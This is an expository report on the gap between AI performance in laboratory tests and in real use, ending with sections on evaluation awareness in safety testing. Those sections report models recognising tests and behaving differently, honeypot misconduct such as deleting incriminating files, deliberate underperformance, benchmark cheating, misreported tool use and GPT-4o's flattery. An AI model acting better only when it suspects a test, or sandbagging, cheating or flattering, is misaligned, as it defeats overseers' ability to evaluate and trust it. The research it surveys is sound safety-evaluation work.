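Performance can also fall without a change of hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which extended almost a year beyond the first. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, review the causes of such changes, which include shifts over time in patients, equipment, guidelines and disease frequency. In one study they cite, models for acute kidney injury continued to rank patients well over nine years, but their risk estimates drifted away from the true rates.

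Monitoring a model for such changes is difficult because the correct diagnosis may arrive late or never. Guan and colleagues describe two kinds of check. If the diagnoses are known, a hospital can compare the model's current score with its original one and raise an alarm when the score drops by more than a set amount. If they are not, it can only watch for changes in the inputs or in the model's answers. Such a change is a reason to investigate but does not prove that accuracy has fallen, since an outbreak would make even a sound model report more disease.

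### Few devices have trials that measure patients' health

A model can remain accurate without helping patients, for instance if no treatment is available. Direct evidence of benefit is rare. HealthDay (2026) summarises a study by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who searched for trials of each of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by early December 2025. They could link about 34 of them (2.5%) to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Twelve studies had posted results, and three had measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

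These numbers show that there is little evidence about the devices, not that the devices fail. A search of one trial registry and one database of publications may also miss studies conducted abroad or under another product name. Evidence is scarce partly because a company can often get a device authorised by showing that it is similar to one already on the market, which leaves little financial reason to pay for a large trial.

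Research on medical AI has a similar gap. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a review of more than 500 studies. Nearly half of the studies used questions in the style of medical exams, and only 5% used data from real patients. The tests without images showed that models can answer many such questions from clues that no real patient would supply.

### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial called MASAI went beyond testing accuracy and randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two forms of breast screening. In the standard form, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a commercial AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

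Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Nearly the same share of women were recalled for a false alarm (1.5% with AI and 1.4% without), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The latest results, from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), therefore concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Many were missed at screening or grew quickly afterwards. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial gives good evidence that halving the number of readings for many scans did not cause many more missed cancers, but it can't establish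 that AI reduced them. Screening caught 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group (80%) and 262 of 355 in the control group (74%).

Several features of the trial probably helped the results to carry over. Technicians take mammograms in standard positions, and the trial used one type of mammography machine, so the inputs varied much less than the photographs from the Thai clinics. Staff took the images of every woman on a fixed schedule, before anyone suspected cancer, so the images contained few traces of clinicians' suspicions for the system to copy. A radiologist still read every mammogram, which limited the damage a misleading cue could do.

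The same features limit how far the results extend. A clinic with other machines, another AI system or less experienced radiologists can't assume the same benefit. A German study that Handler describes offers some support for a wider benefit, since radiologists who could choose whether to consult an AI system found more cancers without more false alarms. But because they chose when to use it, differences between the radiologists or their patients may account for part of the improvement.

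### Hurricane forecasts in the 2026 season

Weather forecasting is one of the clearest successes outside medicine. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks a Google DeepMind model among its best tools, as AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

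In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry compared the model's forecasts with the center's official ones for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted the storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% five days ahead, and their strength about as accurately. The exact margin is uncertain because part of a single season contains few storms. But the center's forecasters could consult the model's predictions before issuing their own, which makes it harder for the model to beat them.

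The inputs help explain why laboratory results carried over. Several times a day, weather services combine readings from satellites, aircraft, balloons and ground stations into an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere, in a standard format. A forecasting model can learn from decades of these estimates and then receive the same kind of data in use. Unlike the inputs to some medical systems, these estimates do not depend on a nurse taking photographs in poor light or reflect a doctor's suspicions.

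The outcomes are also unusually good for testing. Developers can train a model on past years and test it on later ones, which matches how forecasters will use it. Everyone can see where the storm went within days. A forecast doesn't change the storm's path, whereas a sepsis alarm may lead to treatment that prevents the sepsis, making the alarm look like a mistake.

Forecasting models can still fail if their inputs change. A storm may be unlike any in the training data, or a satellite may stop working. Weather services study the second risk with data-denial experiments, in which they leave out one type of observation, rerun the model and measure how much worse the forecasts become. These experiments are input ablations that give the system exactly what it would receive if the instrument failed.

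## Users and standards of acceptance that the laboratory test left out

A system can do worse in use than in testing even when its inputs are good. One reason is that a person may have to question the model and act on its answer. Another is that the people who receive its work may judge it by a stricter standard than the one used in the test. Input ablation can't reveal either problem, because both arise outside the model. For example, deleting a symptom from a medical question can show whether the diagnosis changes, but not which symptoms patients forget to mention or whether they believe the diagnosis.

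### Medical advice from chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to respond as if they had it at home. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

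The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups, and each group gave 600 responses. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The models also answered the same questions alone, with the full text of each scenario.

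| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | below 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | below 44.2% |

The chatbot users chose the right course of action about as often as the control group and were worse at naming relevant conditions, although someone who saw only the first column would expect the models to help a great deal. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did.

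### Where the information went missing

The conversations show that information was lost both in what users told the model and in what they took from its replies. The table gives the share of cases in which a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
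| User's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The first loss averages about 26 percentage points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

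The second loss is larger, at 34 points or more. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. Users therefore did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

Part of the drop in the first row of results may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and a model answering alone may have listed more conditions than the typical user did. The question about what to do is a fairer comparison because it allowed only one answer. The gap on that question was about 12 points, and it was not statistically significant for Llama 3, the weakest model on the question.

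Two common laboratory methods would have failed to predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. For several conditions, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. A good result with simulated users is therefore weak evidence about real people, though developers will be tempted to rely on such tests because they are cheap.

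The participants were not ill. A person with a real headache might describe it better than someone working from a written scenario, or worse if the pain is severe. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms and explaining which possibility is most likely. More medical knowledge alone would probably not have helped much, since the models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the full scenario.

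### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. This has led to fears that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help people do the physical work.

The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, attempting five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use it along with the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: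 growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without the models and 40.4% with them. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that the models made no difference.

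Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it should carry less weight than one planned in advance. If the estimate is right, very large benefits are unlikely for novices using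 these models.

### Why the written tests were a poor guide

The models' scores on written tests measure correct answers, not finished laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is a better comparison for the trial because it also tested novices using models, although their work stayed on a computer. Access to language models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

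Novices can therefore get useful help from the models, at least with tasks they can complete by typing. Physical work is a plausible reason the benefit was smaller in the laboratory trial, but the two studies also had different participants and tasks, so the contrast between them does not prove it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy may be easier to learn from a video than from text.

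The models often made errors in the DNA task, and novices could not easily recognise them. Of the people with models, 40% never uploaded an image to them. Using the models more did not predict success at growing cells. People with models lost confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while people without them increasingly believed that the models would have helped.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The models have improved considerably since the summer of 2025, and people with more practice or better tools might get more help from them. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which someone working alone would first have to set up.

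### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers reject

Standards can differ even when no user comes between the model and the result. Coding benchmarks rely on automatic tests, but the maintainers who decide what goes into an open-source project also consider whether the code is readable, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it might break something the tests do not cover.

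In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of the two standards. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They reviewed the same code that the benchmark's tests had scored, so any difference in the results came from the standard.

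Maintainers don't always agree with one another, and they may reject a change one day that they would accept on another. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted about 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

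Averaged over the five models, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it after. These figures imply that the models' code passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it.

METR's margin of error does not include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 changes. If those changes were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points.

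Maintainers rejected some of the code for its style or because it did not follow the project's conventions. They rejected other code because they found that it broke something else or did not fix the original problem, although it had passed the tests. A hospital or a bank would care more about the second group, so users cannot tell from the overall acceptance rate how often the code fails to work.

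The gap also looks large in terms of the length of task a model can handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of passing the tests on a task that takes a person about 50 minutes, but it had the same chance of satisfying the maintainers only on a task that takes about 8 minutes. METR cautions that these estimates are unstable because most tasks in the benchmark take a similar amount of time.

### How far the result applies to current agents

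Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the change after reading the maintainer's comments, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Many complaints about style might disappear after one round of comments, or if the prompt described the project's conventions. A company that lets its agents revise their work should therefore expect a smaller gap, though METR did not measure how much smaller.

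The study also favoured the models in other ways. METR told the maintainers not to penalise changes for lacking new tests, though a real project might require them, and the models may have seen some of the original fixes in training. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, which might have made them more suspicious or led them to miss faults.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to the agents available in late 2026. It is also unclear whether the gap was growing, shrinking or staying the same. Across the five models, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

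### A company that changed how it reviews code

The standard of acceptance can also change after a system is in use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging adds it to the company's code.

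The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's share of the increase, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer adopted AI tools, with developers whose AI use had not changed as a control. They estimate that AI use had raised output by a factor of about 1.5 by April 2026. The rest of the increase affected all developers at once, and some of it may have come from AI too, for instance through better models. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

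The doubling in pull requests does not seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features increased as well as routine changes.

Review changed much more. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, and the company filled most of the gap with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | End of the study |
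|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A merged pull request in 2026 is weaker evidence of quality than one from 2024, because a person is less likely to have examined it. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many changes that had passed automatic tests. If a company's human reviewers would also have rejected such changes but no longer see them, the faults stay in the code and the company has no record of a rejection.

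There was no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are limited, since people reverse a change only if they notice a problem, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble years later. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on spending for AI tools. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in newer parts of its code, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in parts from before 2022.

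### From code written to software released

Users benefit only when developers release the software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines this step with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

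| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company that measured lines of code would conclude that AI had transformed its productivity, while one that counted releases would see a 30% improvement. Lines are an especially poor measure because a model can write more of them than a person would to do the same job.

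Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to stages of the work that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, let x be the amount of code and h the human effort needed to turn it into finished work, both measured relative to their levels before AI. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

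output = ( ½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³ )^(−1/3).

If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. To raise output further, the developers would have to speed up the human part or automate it as well.

The estimates come from observed behaviour rather than a randomised trial, so developers who were about to become more productive may have been more likely to adopt the tools. Demirer and colleagues found no difference in trends before adoption, which makes this less likely. They also lack data on software that companies build for their own use, where a useful change may never be released publicly.

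Even releasing an app does not guarantee that anyone benefits from it. The number of new apps rose in most of the four large app marketplaces the study examined, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The additional apps may be of low quality, or people may need more time to find them. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

### The 37% gap for business agents

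Neither study of developers' output gives a percentage for the gap between laboratory and deployment performance, because neither has a laboratory score on the same measure. For AI agents in business, Mehta (2025) claims in *Beyond Accuracy* that there is a 37% performance gap between laboratory tests and production (real commercial use), a figure that has been widely repeated.

Mehta did not measure this gap but cites a report on it from Amazon's cloud computing division, under the wrong authors' names. *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024) compares a team of AI agents with a single agent that has all the team's tools. Both attempted the same 30 invented scenarios in each of three areas of business.

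| Area | Team of agents | Single agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Software development | 90% | 53% | 37 points |

The 37 is the difference in the last row, or 27 successful scenarios against 16. The two columns compare different systems on the same outcome measure, and both systems were tested in the laboratory. One language model played the customer, another made up the results of the agents' actions, such as booking a flight, and a third judged whether the agents had succeeded. The report therefore provides no evidence for a 37% gap between the laboratory and production, and the true gap for business agents could be larger or smaller.

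Mehta proposes a combined score for cost, speed, accuracy, security and reliability, and describes it as a better predictor of "production success" than accuracy alone. But the experiments measured success by having 15 specialists rate how ready the agents seemed for deployment, and included no results from actual deployments.

The paper's point about consistency is more useful. It cites tests in which agents succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single attempt but on only 25% when they had to succeed eight times in a row. If every attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, the agents would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 1.7% of tasks. They must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. A company that handles the same request every day needs to know which tasks the agents do reliably, and it can find out in the laboratory by repeating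 each one.

### Robots in simulation and in homes

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, makes a similar comparison for robots. Its summary gives success rates of 89.4% in software simulations and 12% on "real household tasks", and describes a wide gap between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes.

The detailed results later in the same report show that both figures come from simulations. The first is from RLBench, a set of 18 short tasks such as picking up or stacking objects, with 100 training demonstrations per task. The second is from BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 longer household activities that its designers chose by asking people what they would like robots to do. The best team in a 2025 competition fully completed 12.4% of the activities it was tested on, and scored 26% with credit for partial completion.

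The two figures therefore describe different programs on different tasks in the same kind of setting. The length and difficulty of the tasks probably explain more of the difference than the move from a laboratory to a home does. Even in a simulator, a robot with an 89.4% chance of completing each step would complete an activity of 19 independent steps only about 12% of the time.

Robots may well do worse in real homes than in simulated ones, where nobody moves the furniture and every object behaves as the software predicts. The summary's two percentages do not measure that difference.

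## Why conduct in safety tests can differ from conduct in use

Many safety tests give an AI model an opportunity to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself, and record what it does. The company, the emails and the files in such a test are usually invented. If the model can detect signs of this, its behaviour may depend on them, just as an image classifier's output can depend on the pen marks beside skin lesions. Those signs are missing in deployment, so a model could pass the test and still misbehave when a similar opportunity arises there.

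Let a be the share of test cases that the model takes for tests, and b the share of real cases that it takes for tests. Let m₁ be its rate of misconduct when it suspects a test, and m₀ its rate when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike,

misconduct in use − misconduct in the test = (a − b) × (m₀ − m₁).

Suppose a model classifies 80% of tests and 5% of real cases as tests. If it misbehaves in 10% of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests, its rate of misconduct is 2% in tests and 9.5% in use. A model whose behaviour did not depend on this classification would have no gap, however accurately it identified tests. Most published figures measure how often models identify tests, and far fewer measure how much their behaviour changes when they do.

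### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions being tested, either in its answer or in the reasoning it writes beforehand. They can also ask the model to classify a situation as a test or real use, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity.

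How often a model mentions being tested can differ from how well it recognises tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, includes results from the UK's AI Security Institute on an early version. In the institute's invented scenarios, the model remarked on being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models to classify situations as tests or real use, the new model did about as well as the older ones. Apparently, it was more inclined to mention tests but no better at recognising them.

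Remarks about being tested can also become more common because a model refuses more often. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributes the increase more to the number and wording of the model's refusals than to changes in its reasoning about tests.

The rate also depends heavily on the test, so a single figure for a model means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing 58% of the time in the early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found refusals or remarks of this kind in about 13% of its automated audits.

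A model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic used to publish results on three families of scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that scenarios in all three families were tests. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably also recognised the many similar variants on which it made no remark, and withheld the full results as unrepresentative.

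### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can remark that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark made such remarks at the highest rate Apollo had found. It called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" (staged opportunities to misbehave), but it also acted covertly and deliberately underperformed in Apollo's tests.

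Apollo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was, in at least some cases, more honest in runs where its reasoning showed strong awareness that it was being tested. This is only a correlation. Careful reasoning might lead a model both to notice what is odd about a scenario and to decide to be honest. To find out whether recognising a test changes behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition while holding everything else constant.

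The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* covers an experiment that edited a model's written reasoning. Covert behaviour became more common when the researchers removed passages about being in a test, and rarer when they inserted such passages from other runs. The effect was statistically clear but partial. The speaker guesses that the model was weighing several considerations, or that it still recognised the test after the visible passages were removed.

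### Making tests resemble real use

One way to test whether a model's conduct depends on signs of a test is to remove those signs from the input. Anthropic's automated audits start from about 400 short scenario descriptions. One model plays the user and the surroundings, the model under test responds, and another model scores the conversation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added a filter that rejected messages with needless hints of a test. The filter reduced measured awareness of being tested by about 25% and increased misconduct by about 5%.

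Misconduct would rise in this way if recognizing the test had been suppressing it. But the rise is small, and a scenario with fewer absurdities may be more tempting even to a model that isn't thinking about tests. Many signs of a test also survived the filter, so a better filter might have had a larger effect.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI replaced invented scenarios with real conversations from ChatGPT users who allow it to use their data. OpenAI removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct. After the release, OpenAI grades the new model's real conversations in the same way, so the outcome measure is the same in the laboratory and in deployment, which is rare among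 comparisons in this field.

OpenAI also had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests such as SWE-bench. If these labels reflect what the model recognises, a and b are nearly equal for the simulation, so recognition can't cause much of a gap, whatever the model does when it suspects a test.

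Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked forecasts from simulated deployment against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They compared these forecasts with those from OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparable cases, the rate of some misconduct changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the usual tests in 7.

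For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of exact rates were better than assuming no change since the previous model in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. Even with the signs of a test removed, the simulated software still differed from the real software, especially in the tools available to the model, and they attribute most of the largest errors to these differences.

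Outside researchers can use the method with public conversations. OpenAI tried it with about 100,000 conversations from a collection called WildChat. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

Replayed conversations differ from honeypot tests in much more than the signs of a test. Ordinary chats seldom offer a chance to blackmail someone, and replaying them can't measure misconduct that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. A low rate of misconduct in replayed conversations is therefore good evidence about everyday use but poor evidence about the rare, high-stakes situations that honeypots imitate.

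### Reducing the internal signal

The other way to test the dependence is to keep the scenario the same and change the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 14 directions in that activity that seemed to represent the idea of a test or a related idea. Four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers recorded the activity after "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activity after the same sentence with "real" instead. The difference is a direction that points from real towards fictional. The other ten came from a tool that separates a model's activity into recognisable themes, such as "fake or suspicious content".

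During the test, the researchers pushed the activity h the opposite way at every token:

h′ = h − c × v,

where c sets the strength. The table shows the results on three sets of honeypots. The last column gives the highest rate of misconduct for any direction.

| Honeypots | Remarks on testing, normal model | Misconduct, normal model | Misconduct, signal reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mixed temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
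| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the mixed temptations, the model remarked on testing less often when the signal was reduced for any of the 14 directions, but its misconduct increased for only some of them. The rate of remarks poorly predicted the effect on conduct, since the model remarked on testing in every research sabotage case but changed its conduct in at most a few.

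Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the mixed temptations. With the most effective direction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore lost about three quarters of its advantage on them. On research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all of its advantage. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and reducing the signal sometimes made it misbehave more than Claude Sonnet 4 did on the mixed temptations. Anthropic concludes that recognition of tests explains part of the improvement during training, and that the model also improved in ways that do not depend on recognizing tests.

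### What else the intervention may have changed

An intervention strong enough to suppress a model's thoughts of being tested may also damage its reasoning, just as a black patch can confuse an image classifier. In one scenario, the model could delete files that would expose its own misconduct. It normally refused at length. After the researchers suppressed the direction for "testing", it did its routine tasks and deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

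As a control, the researchers pushed along ten random themes with the same strength as the ten chosen ones. Misconduct stayed at zero on the mixed temptations, so a push of that strength is not enough by itself to cause it. The control is weaker for the four directions from prompt pairs, including the one in the file-deletion case, because their strengths varied and the random pushes did not match them. The researchers also chose the strengths by trial and error to produce large effects without making the output incoherent.

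A direction might also combine the idea of a test with the idea of acting ethically, in which case suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the paired prompts do not mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out. Some supporting evidence comes from 1,000 responses that the earlier version produced without any intervention. Activity on the test-related themes helped predict which of these were misaligned, even among those with no remark about testing, but the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

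The 8–9% figure could also be wrong in the other direction. The model often has several signs that a scenario is fake, and deleting one internal direction can leave the same information available elsewhere, as Jiang's experiments with refitted probes showed. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the model would misbehave if it believed the scenarios were real.

Early use in real work showed no sign of a hidden problem. Anthropic's staff used versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for programming, and a monitor examined about 10% of the model's actions. It found occasional careless handling of security but no more concerning behaviour than in earlier models. But ordinary programming, like the replayed chats, offers few opportunities for serious misconduct.

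### Newer models

Models' recognition of tests has continued to rise, but evidence about its effects remains limited. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity seems largely to differ between tests and real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

Anthropic's later audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 use a single measure for the model's recognition of a test and the effect of that recognition. An investigating model examines the internal activity, and a judge gives a high score if recognition seems to have shaped a concrete choice. 43% of the audits got a high score, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the figure doesn't show the direction or size of the effect on conduct. This seems right, because a judge can find it plausible that recognition influenced a choice, but only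 a comparison with and without recognition can show what the model would otherwise have chosen.

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests, according to the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Apollo had already found such awareness in 41.1% of the older model's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. That would follow if GPT-6.2 Astra behaves better when it recognizes a test, but if recognition makes no difference, the scores suggest that the two models are about equally aligned.

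A small experiment on another new model did find a large effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered an easy way to cheat, with and without this opening line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line reduced the model's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but reduced Claude Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

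This is a counterfactual input that adds the sign of a test instead of removing it. The added line may also remind the model to follow the rules, because it says that someone is measuring the model's behaviour. A comparison with a line that gives this reminder without mentioning a benchmark would help separate the two effects. The result also comes from a single environment, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated anyway on a standard programming task with a flawed scoring program.

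### A failure that involved no recognition

A model can also pass its tests and misbehave in use because nobody tested for that behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before releasing the update. The update did well on prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

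The user trial could not fill that gap, because people often like flattery. A more flattering model may have done better in the trial because of the same flattery that made it less reliable. The training had a similar weakness. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes this helped weaken another reward that had limited flattery.

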